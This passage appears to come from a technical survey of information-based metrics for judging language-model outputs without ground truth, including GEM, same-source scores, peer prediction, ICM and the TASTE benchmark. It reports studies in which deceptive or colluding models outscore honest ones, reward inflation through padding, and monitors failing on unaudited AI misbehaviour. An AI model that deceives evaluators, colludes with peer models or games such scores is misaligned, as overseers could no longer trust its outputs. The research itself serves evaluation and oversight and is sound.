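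The rewriting step mattered a great deal. Without it, GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades was only 0.30. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o as the rewriting model, the correlation was 0.27, and GEM gave higher scores to padded reviews and to one of the two kinds of reworded reviews. Anyone who uses GEM should therefore repeat these tests with the models they choose.

The choice of synopsis can also change the ranking. Xu and colleagues scored ICLR reviews by 20 language models, and several models beat the average human reviewer on GEM and on GEM-S with the abstract as the synopsis. When the synopsis also included the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers came first. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models being good at repeating what authors had already said about their own papers, which human reviewers often don't do.

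### Asking whether two answers share a source

GEM needs token probabilities, which some companies don't provide for their models. Robertson and Koyejo avoid this by using a language model as the critic described in the previous section. They ask it whether two answers seem to come from the same source, both for matched pairs, which do, and for mismatched pairs, which don't. The score is

$$\text{"yes" rate on matched pairs} - \text{"yes" rate on mismatched pairs.}$$

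The score is the rate at which the model says "yes" to matched pairs minus the rate at which it says "yes" to mismatched pairs. This equals the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate minus 1, which is the critic's lower bound on total-variation information. If the model says "yes" to 85% of the matched pairs and 10% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.85 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.75. Generic answers that would fit any source get a score of zero, because the model says "yes" to every pair.

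Robertson and Koyejo tested this on ten datasets: two of translations, seven of summaries and one of peer reviews. For each source text, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 answers under different instructions. The "good faith" instructions were to be accurate or to change only the style, and the "problematic" ones were to distort the content or make little effort. The same model then answered the same-source question and, for comparison, judged which of two answers was better.

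The same-source score rated the good-faith answers higher on all ten datasets, by 1.8 to 7.2 standard deviations. When the judge could see the source text, it separated the groups by at least half a standard deviation on nine datasets and beat the same-source score on two of them. Without the source text, it reached that separation on only four datasets (the paper's text says six, but its table shows four), and on three datasets it rated the problematic answers higher on average.

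A harder test is distinguishing pairs of faithful answers from pairs in which one answer is problematic. Robertson and Koyejo report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random faithful pair scores higher than a random pair with a problematic answer. Guessing gives 0.5. The same-source score reached 0.70 to 0.77 for translations and summaries, and the judge reached 0.65 to 0.74 with access to the source.

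For peer reviews, the same-source score had an AUC of only 0.54. The average score was 0.901 for faithful reviews, 0.894 for low-effort reviews and 0.818 for real human reviews. The same-source question is probably too easy for peer reviews, since even a low-effort review usually mentions what the paper is about. The score can distinguish reviews of different papers, but it is little help in telling which of two reviews of the same paper is more careful.

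### Comparing twelve designs

GEM, GPPM and the same-source score differ in several ways at once, so a direct comparison can't show which difference matters. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, from August 2026, separates four design choices:

- **Information measure:** Shannon's or total variation.
- **Estimation method:** a direct estimate of how much the candidate raises the probability of the reference, or a comparison of matched and mismatched pairs.
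- **Unit of text:** tokens, single statements or whole texts.
- **Source of predictions:** a model's token probabilities, or its answers to questions about the texts.

The last two choices can be combined in only three ways, because token probabilities work only with tokens and questions work with statements or whole texts. This gives twelve designs in all, including GEM, the same-source score and a version of GPPM.

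One of the nine new designs applies the same-source idea to individual claims. A model splits the reference into claims, then checks in another call whether the candidate supports each one. If the candidate supports 6 of the 10 claims in its own reference but only 1 in 10 claims from unrelated references, it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

The comparison used seven datasets. Three contained reviews (one of conference papers and two of students' work), two contained summaries, and two contained answers to questions. There were three tests:

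- **Correlation with human ratings:** Do the scores rank texts as people do? Four datasets had suitable ratings.
- **Loss of content:** Does the average score fall significantly when someone removes or corrupts content? There were 37 combinations of dataset and alteration.
- **Inflation without content:** Does the average score stay the same or fall when someone rewords or pads a text, or changes its tone? A significant rise counted as a failure. There were 30 combinations.

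To save computation, the last two tests covered only the strongest design from each of the three groups. Here are the results for those designs and for four language models that graded the texts directly:

| Metric | Student reviews, set 1 | Student reviews, set 2 | News summaries | Medical answers | Failures on loss of content (of 37) | Failures on inflation (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
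| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| Same source, whole texts | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| Total variation, single statements | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |

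The first four columns of numbers are rank correlations with human ratings. A model judge has the highest correlation on each dataset, but every judge gave significantly higher scores to inflated texts in at least 18 of the 30 tests. Human raters may share this weakness, since Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which meaningless padding raised people's ratings of reviews. A high correlation with human ratings therefore doesn't guarantee that a metric ignores padding.

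Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 inflation tests as a judge but none when it answered the questions for the two total-variation metrics, so a weak model doesn't fully explain the failures. The judges also preferred fluent answers with little substance. When a model wrote medical answers from limited context, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals. The statement-level metric neither rewarded nor penalized those answers.

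Zero failures on the inflation test is limited evidence that a metric is robust, because a noisy metric can pass when the rise in its score is too uncertain to be significant. On conference reviews, GEM failed the rewording test with a rise of 0.07 ± 0.05 standard deviations. On medical answers, the whole-text metric passed it with a rise of 0.08 ± 0.15. The whole-text metric also failed to detect a loss of content in 15 of 37 tests. The statement-level metric failed only 3 of those tests, so the evidence for its robustness is stronger.

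The four choices also interact. With token probabilities, Shannon's measure worked well when estimated directly, but the version with mismatched pairs had correlations of −0.22 and −0.36 with the ratings of student reviews. That version subtracts the probability ratio for a mismatched pair without taking its logarithm, so one large overestimate can dominate the score. Total variation avoids this problem because it needs only a yes or no for each pair.

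All the alterations were fixed in advance, so the comparison didn't test what happens when a model in training searches for new ways to raise its score.

### Why the guarantee weakens in practice

The data-processing inequality protects the true mutual information, but a language model only approximates the probabilities. Suppose the expected score S is always within ε of the true information, for the original answer A and for every altered version A′. Then

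$$E[S(A',B)] \;\le\; I(A';B)+\varepsilon \;\le\; I(A;B)+\varepsilon \;\le\; E[S(A,B)]+2\varepsilon.$$

An alteration can therefore raise the expected score by up to twice the worst error, ε. If ε is 0.05, an original worth 0.40 might score only 0.35, while an altered version worth 0.38 might score 0.43. The alteration would then raise the score by 0.08 despite losing information.

The weak point is the requirement that the error be small for every text, including strange texts that someone might write to raise a score, even those unlike anything the model has seen. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* calls this a strong condition and therefore treats experiments as essential.

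For GEM, a tighter bound follows from the properties of log-loss. The expected score is exactly

$$E[\text{GEM}] = I(A;B) + D_{\text{without}} - D_{\text{with}},$$

where the two D terms are the extra log-loss that the evaluation model pays for its imperfect probabilities, without and with the candidate in view. Altering the candidate cannot raise I(A;B) and has no effect on the second term. It can only reduce the third, and never below zero. The most that an alteration can gain is therefore the model's extra log-loss on the *original* text. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for two candidates, where one candidate's answers are a garbled version of the other's.

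Even this bound is loose for long texts. An extra loss of 0.1 bits per token adds up to 30 bits over a 300-token reference. The average GEM scores of the 20 models that reviewed ICLR papers spanned about 11 units, or 16 bits if the logarithms were natural. With a 30-bit error, the theorem alone could not rule out that clever rewording had produced the whole ranking.

The formula also shows that GEM scores depend on the evaluation model, so they aren't really counts of bits. The same reviews by Claude 3 Opus scored 25.8 with a large evaluation model and 60.9 with a small one. A smaller model may be worse at predicting the reference without the candidate, so the candidate improves its prediction more. The two evaluation models ranked the 20 reviewers almost identically (a correlation of 0.93), so the scores are still useful for comparing reviewers.

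An honest edit can reduce the third term too. When the rewording prompt let a model reorganize conference reviews, GEM scores rose slightly, perhaps because the new order made the reviews easier to match with the reference. Like the usable information in the previous section, a GEM score can rise without any new content in the text.

Even with better probabilities, someone could fill an answer with true but useless details from the source, which would make it easier to match with other answers. The data-processing inequality does not apply to such padding, because it covers only changes that add no information about the source. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that padding could raise the score while making the answer worse, but they did not test it.

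### Training models on the log ratio

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a log ratio like GEM's to evaluate and train language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Each participant scores well if its answer helps another model, called the expert, predict the other participants' answers.

The expert can be much weaker than the participants. The experiments used experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and participants with up to 405 billion. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, and the expert read each participant's full written reasoning.

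Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less truthful. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and the scoring used no correct answers. Choosing the better answer by a model judge's grades worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

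In the evaluation experiments, some participants had instructions to deceive. A model judge was worse than chance at telling deceptive participants from honest ones when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. The peer score worked better as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

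Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone gains little from a witness, but a weaker juror has to rely on the witness, so the witness's honesty matters more. A capable expert already gives the other answers a high probability, so an honest answer can add little to the log ratio.

The same effect makes the choice of expert important. The honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participant. The scores of single answers correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the expert had 500 million parameters, −0.04 when it had 3 billion, and −0.16 when it had 7 billion, while a judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative values. Qiu and colleagues recommend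 choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers.

The correlation between scores and accuracy also depends on the subject. When both were averaged within each domain, it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A good result on mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence that the method will work for questions of taste or recall.

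The theory shows that honesty is an equilibrium if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, provided there are enough participants and experts from the same population. Participants could still collude in either case. In tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

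## When a high score reflects shared errors or reversed answers

Models that deceive in the same way can outscore honest ones, but scores can also mislead without any deception. Mutual information with a label reflects everything that helps predict the label, including the labeller's habits. If a grader favours long answers, a predictor can score well by measuring length instead of correctness.

### A predictor that reads only the length

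Suppose half the answers in a set are correct, and half are long, independently of whether they are correct. For 40% of the answers, the grader marks long ones "correct" and short ones "incorrect". The grader labels another 20% accurately and the remaining 40% by coin toss. One predictor uses only an answer's length, and another uses whether the answer is actually correct.

| Predictor | Matches the label | Information about the label | Information about the truth | Information about the label, given the length |
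|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the length | 70% | 0.119 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Knows the truth | 60% | 0.029 bits | 1 bit | 0.035 bits |

The predictor that uses only length matches the label on the 40% of answers that the grader judged by length and on half of the rest. It scores four times as much as the predictor that is given every true answer, which scores 0.029 bits. If label errors were independent of the predictions, no predictor could score more than 0.029 bits on these labels. The length-based predictor can exceed that limit because the errors are not independent of its predictions.

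Collecting more labels makes this worse. Suppose many graders mark every answer, and each independently chooses whether to mark it by its length, by its truth or by a coin flip. On average, 80% of graders mark a long correct answer "correct", and 60% do so for a long incorrect answer, 40% for a short correct one and 20% for a short incorrect one. The majority of a large panel therefore marks every long answer "correct" and every short one "incorrect". Against the majority label, a predictor that reports only length scores a full bit, while one that reports the truth scores zero.

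Agreement between graders is also misleading. Two of these graders agree on 60% of the answers. The earlier formula for two judges with independent errors would put each grader's accuracy at 72%, but it is only 60%.

### Why the data-processing inequality doesn't help

The data-processing inequality applies only when one report is an altered version of the other, so it can't be used to compare a report about length with a report about correctness.

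A judge who knows both the length and the truth would provide 0.154 bits about the label by reporting both, and by the inequality, no other report from this judge can provide more. But if the form has room for only one yes/no answer, reporting the truth scores 0.029 bits and reporting the length scores 0.119, so a judge who wants a high score will report the length.

For their same-source score, Robertson and Koyejo prove that judges cannot gain by altering their "signal", which is whatever they noticed about the item. "Truthful" in such a theorem means reporting the signal unaltered, so a judge can be truthful even if its signal is mostly about length.

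### Comparing items with the same cue

A scorer who suspects that length matters can compare long answers only with long ones and short only with short ones. Conditional mutual information is the average of the scores within these groups. For a cue C,

$$I(F;Y|C) = H(Y|C) - H(Y|F,C) = \sum_c p(c)\,I(F;Y|C=c).$$

The length-reader gives the same answer to every item in a group, so its conditional score is zero. The truth-knower's score rises slightly, from 0.029 to 0.035 bits, because grouping the items by length removes some of the variation in the labels that isn't due to the truth.

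This works only for recorded cues. If the grader also favours a confident tone and nobody measured tone, a predictor that reads tone keeps its whole advantage. An inaccurate record is not much better than none. If the recorded length category is wrong for 10% of the answers, the length-reader still has a conditional score of 0.044 bits, above the truth-knower's 0.033.

Many cues are also partly legitimate evidence. If long answers are correct more often, predictions based on length contain some information about the truth, but conditioning on length excludes that information from the score. Reporting the score with and without conditioning shows how much of it depends on the cue.

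Each extra group also adds to the upward bias of a plug-in estimate. For a yes/no predictor, sorting 500 items into ten groups raises the bias from 0.0014 to 0.014 bits, which is about 40% of the score that the predictor that knows the truth gets here.

Finally, neither the prediction nor the label can be able to influence the cue. Suppose an office flags every case where the forecast and the label disagree. The forecast then determines the label among both the flagged and the unflagged cases. If the labels are evenly split, a forecaster who tosses a coin would get a conditional score of 1 bit.

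### Answers that are reliably wrong

As in the earlier example of swapped answers, a judge who is wrong 80% of the time scores 0.278 bits, the same as one who is right 80% of the time. To tell them apart, a scorer can also report how much more often the correct answer is "yes" after the judge says "yes" than after the judge says "no". The difference is +60 percentage points for the accurate judge (80% minus 20%) and −60 for the reversed one. With more than two possible answers, the scorer can instead list the most common label after each answer.

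Log-loss also reveals the reversal. If both judges state 80% confidence, the good judge has a log-loss of 0.722 bits and the reversed judge has 1.922 bits, with the extra 1.2 bits due to miscalibration.

Neither check works if the only reference is a peer who may also have reversed the answers. The scorer then needs a few items with known answers. If a judge is either right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time, the majority result on five randomly chosen items with known answers correctly shows which is the case 94% of the time, and nine items raise this to 98%.

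Reversal is a practical problem for contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding out what a language model "believes" without using any labels. CCS looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Swapping "true" and "false" satisfies this requirement equally well, so *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports whichever of the two versions is more accurate. Choosing between them requires labels and raises the average score of even a useless method. On the paper's test of 933 pairs of chatbot replies, random answers scored this way would average about 51%. CCS reached 53%, after the best layer of the network was also selected, so it may have found very little.

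Mutual information ignores the names of the answers, which helps when judges use a scale differently. Suppose a lenient reviewer gives a 9 to papers they think are good and a 7 to papers they think are weak, while a strict reviewer gives a 5 and a 3. They never give the same score. But if half the papers are good and each reviewer judges papers correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, their scores share 0.096 bits, the same as if both reviewers used the same two numbers.

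*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides a likely example of shared errors. It compares three language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On six of seven sets of graded ratings, all four models gave lower average ratings than people did. For essays by language learners, Jev matched the human label only 13.4% of the time, while one human rater matched the others' rounded average 51.4% of the time. Unstated rating conventions could explain some of the gap. Also, 46.8% of the essay labels were averages exactly halfway between two levels, which the researchers rounded up. If a judge rated every essay exactly one level too low, its ratings would never match the labels, but a reader who knew about the shift could recover every label from them.

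### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues' own method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), applies the idea of shared information to a single model. It starts with a pretrained language model and a set of unlabelled examples, such as solutions to maths problems. It then searches for labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. For a set D of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

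$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \,|\, x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\big) - \text{contradictions},$$

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search usually starts with about eight random labels and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the others.
2. Resolve any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if necessary.
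3. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

The first part of the score is negative log-loss, so maximizing it lowers the labels' conditional entropy. Mutual information also increases with the labels' total entropy, but this part of the score doesn't, so it can be maximized by labeling every claim "true", which makes the labels perfectly predictable but uninformative. The penalty for contradictions prevents this. If "A is better than B" is true, "B is better than A" must be false, so the labels can't all be the same. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty on the task of choosing the better chatbot reply, the search almost always gave every claim the same label.

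They fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The table shows accuracy on new items.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference or human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this claim true or a misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
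| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

Human annotators were right about the blog posts only 60% of the time, so the method found something in the model that people could not have taught it. For the chatbot replies, the method is compared with training on labels that each came from one person, and the "correct" answer is the majority view of four people.

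Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it matched a version trained on high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. They had originally reported a clearer win for an assistant based on the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the grader preferred in 60% of comparisons. In both cases the grader was another Anthropic model, so shared preferences may have affected the results.

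ICM finds concepts that are salient to the model, meaning ones the model readily uses to tell examples apart, and it can fail to find others. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's idea of a good poem.

Another test suggests that the errors in ICM's labels follow a pattern. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. The model performed worse with the corrupted labels than with ICM's. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, the remaining mistakes also fit that understanding, and predictability can't reveal them.

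### When a salient but wrong concept wins

It is unclear how much of this success came from mutual predictability. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, asked the model for labels, removed the contradictions and trained on the result. This nearly matched training on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA. They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, ICM's labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples.

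The contradiction rule may also make the TruthfulQA result too high. The dataset has several answers to each question, and the search uses the rule to identify which of them have the same true label. One obviously false answer can therefore show that several others are false, even if the model couldn't judge those on their own.

The same group then built datasets in which something other than the truth stands out. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a cue to one of them at random. As in the length example, the cue was independent of the truth. When the cue was a character who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the cue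 was extra punctuation, and within 2 when it was a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

Naturally occurring cues can be stronger still. Each statement in one political dataset had a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. The prompt asked for accuracy, but every method except ensembles of one type of probe (a simple rule that reads the model's internal activity) gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists answer length as one reason for poor results on another dataset. On a mix of maths questions and questions of political values, one method marked every liberal answer correct.

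These experiments used a substitute for ICM that takes less compute and feeds the model's answers back to it as examples. In the earlier work, the substitute's labels were about as accurate as ICM's. The evidence against ICM is therefore indirect, but nothing in ICM's score would favour truth over a more salient concept.

### Does shared information track quality?

Defenders of information scores can accept that some of the information measured isn't about the truth. Robertson and Koyejo argue that distorting an answer usually makes it both less informative and worse, so the information preserved can stand in for quality. Their results on good-faith and problematic answers support this. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models received higher peer scores across 85 subjects, and that the scores identified honest models better as the number of participants grew.

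Qiu and colleagues also respond directly to the worry about shared errors. They argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who gets it wrong can't predict the right answer. A well-informed source should therefore help an expert predict even mistaken peers. In the length example, this is true of the judge who reports everything, who scores 0.154 bits against the length-reader's 0.119, but not of the judge who gives only the correct answer.

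Critics reply that models have too much in common for agreement to count as independent evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

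The 60% figure needs careful interpretation, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and the answer key may be wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions and two models make independent mistakes. If each model is right 70% of the time, they give the same answer on 40% of the questions where both are marked wrong. This rises to 73% if each is right 90% of the time, because most of the matching answers are correct ones that the key marks wrong. Mistakes in the key could therefore explain part of the similarity between models' errors and part of its growth with accuracy.

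Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern in judges. When Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label, the language models gave the same verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected from independent errors. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or a shared tendency to give low ratings could also make judges agree more with each other than with people. Clearer evidence comes from a reasoning task with known answers. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes groups of models that were given a reworked version of the task and reached almost total agreement, mostly on wrong answers.

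The two sides have largely tested different things. The bad answers in Robertson and Koyejo's experiments came from many different instructions, so they were unlikely to resemble each other. The results support using information to detect careless or idiosyncratic answers, but they provide much less evidence about a mistake that nearly every model makes.

### Telling truth from shared bias

Planted cues can reveal a bias even when nobody knows which answers are correct. In the length example, a scorer could pad a random half of the answers without changing their content. The grader would mark 70% of the long answers "correct" and only 30% of the short ones, and correctness couldn't explain the difference because the lengths were chosen at random. Robertson and Koyejo ran a test of this kind on summaries of Reddit posts. Inserting a fixed pattern of markers raised the same-source score by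 0.11 without changing the content. The score still distinguished faithful from problematic answers, but its AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.72. Planted cues can only test for biases that someone already suspects.

Judges from different backgrounds can expose cues that nobody suspected. Suppose another grader ignores length, records the truth 20% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. The length-reader scores zero against that grader, while the truth-knower still scores 0.029 bits. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports that combining models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families made their errors more diverse and their consensus more informative. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that choosing models from different companies is not enough. Human experts who learned the subject in different ways would be a better test, provided they don't share the bias.

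Audited items give the most direct evidence because they show how predictions relate to the truth. A predictor that uses only the length has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 random items right. Kim and colleagues recommend this kind of check for every model-judge pair, since a judge that shares a model's mistakes will overrate it.

The audited items must resemble the ones that matter. The truth is often easy to see in answers that people can check, and the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested did much better on such material. They give the opposite example of a system that looks for AIs breaking the law in ways humans would not notice. Nobody could audit its verdicts on those cases, so it might fail without anyone knowing.

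## A worked case: AI models judging research proposals

In the TASTE benchmark, an AI model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one a particular researcher preferred. The researcher's preference is the label, and nobody can audit it because no observable fact settles which proposal is better. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so in 77%.

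The published results include accuracies but no information scores. The figures in bits below come from applying the formulas in the earlier sections to those accuracies. Here, the truth T is the choice that most qualified researchers would make after careful thought, and the label Y is the choice that one of them recorded.

### How the researchers made the labels

Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of three proposals, first alone and then in pairs, discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The whole process took each researcher about ten minutes per proposal.

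Before the discussions, a researcher's preference agreed with those of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement across all the revised preferences was no better, at 49%, but preferences that researchers then held with strong confidence agreed with outsiders' preferences 68% of the time. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the conversations seem to have added something beyond what averaging provides.

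Some of the disagreement came from mistakes that more careful reading would fix, but some was genuine. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, somebody had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers expected different experimental results, and in 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After they limited each proposal to ten appearances, 92 pairs remained, and estimated agreement was 77%. The results may not apply to closer choices, because a researcher had a strong opinion on every pair.

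The 77% is a rough estimate. For many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from the outside researchers who had read it and compared the two. Seven pairs produced only ties, which left 85. Removing different pairs to meet the ten-appearance limit would have given between 70% and 82%. On the 50 pairs for which an outside researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues report 83%.

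### From accuracy to bits

The conversion assumes that the two possible answers are equally common and that errors are equally likely in both directions. Both assumptions are reasonable here. Each model saw every pair in both orders, so the preferred proposal came first exactly half the time, and averaging its two answers gives one verdict per pair that does not depend on the order. The label therefore has 1 bit of entropy, and a judge who matches it with probability a provides

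$$I = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a) \text{ bits.}$$

| Judge | Matches the label | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 0.029 bits |
| Another researcher | 77% | 0.222 bits |
| Someone who always knows the truth | 87% | 0.436 bits |

A gap of 17 percentage points becomes a factor of nearly eight in bits, because accuracy close to 50% carries almost no information.

The last row comes from the formula for two judges who make independent errors at the same rate. If they agree 77% of the time, each is right 87% of the time. A perfect predictor would then match the label on 87% of the pairs, so a predictor could score above the human figure.

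The same label error lowers the model's score. With 13% of the labels wrong, a model that matches 60% of them is right about (0.60 − 0.133) ÷ (1 − 0.265) = 64% of the time, so its predictions carry 0.054 bits of information about the truth. A researcher who is right 87% of the time still scores far higher.

These results depend on the 77% agreement rate. If agreement were 70%, the ceiling would be 0.31 bits and the model's corrected accuracy would be 66%. At 82%, they would be 0.53 bits and 62.5%. The results also depend on the assumption that the labels and the outsiders are equally accurate, which is doubtful here because the label comes from a researcher with strong confidence, while the outsiders could have any level of confidence. If the labels were right 95% of the time and the outsiders 80%, they would still agree on 77% of the pairs, but the ceiling would be 0.71 bits and the model's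 corrected accuracy would be 61%.

One published breakdown offers a weak check. If errors are independent, a label that outsiders dispute is much more likely to be wrong, so a model that predicts the truth better than chance should match a smaller share of the disputed labels. For a model that is right 64% of the time, the simple error model predicts matches on roughly 63% of the undisputed pairs and 50% of the disputed ones. Fable 5 matched 64% of the undisputed pairs and 56% of the disputed ones, which is a reasonable fit, but only 16 pairs were disputed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came second overall and matched 57% and 56%, respectively.

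### Is 60% better than chance?

Fable 5's score may be due to chance. On 92 pairs, small-sample bias gives a model that guesses an average score of about 0.008 bits, and subtracting this from Fable 5's 0.029 bits leaves 0.021 bits. The test statistic is 2 × 92 × ln 2 × 0.029 = 3.7. With one degree of freedom, a model that guesses would score at least 0.029 bits about 5.4% of the time, counting the cases where it is wrong more often than right. A scorer would need about 200 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60% at the 5% significance level.

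This test also doesn't account for Fable 5 being one of 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested. If 19 models had tossed coins independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. The actual extremes were 60% and 41%. Real models tend to make similar choices, which would make such extremes a little less likely by luck, but the scores are still discouragingly close to what chance would produce.

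The pairs are not independent either. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them is likely to get several pairs wrong. If results on pairs that share one of these proposals had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the accuracy would rise from 5.2 to 7.7 percentage points, even with the other 52 pairs treated as independent. Fable 5's accuracy would then be only 1.3 standard errors above chance.

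Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller Anthropic model, scored 56% overall but only 40% on the 52 pairs without those four proposals. It must therefore have matched about 77% of the labels on the other 40 pairs, apparently because it judged a few frequently repeated proposals the same way the researchers did.

The labels also come from few people. Six of the ten researchers supplied all 92, and two of those six supplied 65. A model whose judgments happened to agree with those two would score well, but it might not if it agreed with the other eight instead. A realistic interval would require resampling whole proposals and whole researchers.

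There is also evidence in Fable 5's favour. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more, and from 46% to 58% in a separate test where it scored one proposal at a time. It kept its lead on the 52 pairs without the four common proposals, at 62%. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, it reached 69% when it could see the questions, which would be hard to explain by luck if the pairs were independent. But it scored 46% without the scoring guide the researchers had used. Fable 5 probably has some information about the labels, but TASTE is too small to show how much.

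### Scores below chance

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest accuracy, 41%. Its mutual information was 0.024 bits, about four fifths of Fable 5's, because being wrong 59% of the time scores the same as being right 59% of the time. On the 52 pairs without the common proposals, the ranking reverses completely. Gemini's 27% accuracy scores 0.159 bits, while Fable 5's 62% scores 0.042.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reports a rerun with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. In the original tests, OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, each scored 48%, while Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%. So newer models are not always better at this task. A table that listed only bits could hide the below-chance result, since any accuracy below 40% gives more bits than Fable 5's 60%.

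A score below 50% is not enough reason to reverse a model's answers. Random guessing would average about 54% on 92 pairs if the scorer always reported the higher of the original and reversed scores. The reversal has to hold on new pairs before it counts as usable information.

Some of the reversal probably has a real cause, though. In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answer the same research question. When they could see that question, 16 of the 19 models matched fewer than half of the labels on these pairs. Fable 5 matched 31% of them and 69% of the labels on the other pairs. Each rate gives 0.107 bits of mutual information, but one is below 50% and the other is above it, so pooling the two kinds of pair hides most of the information.

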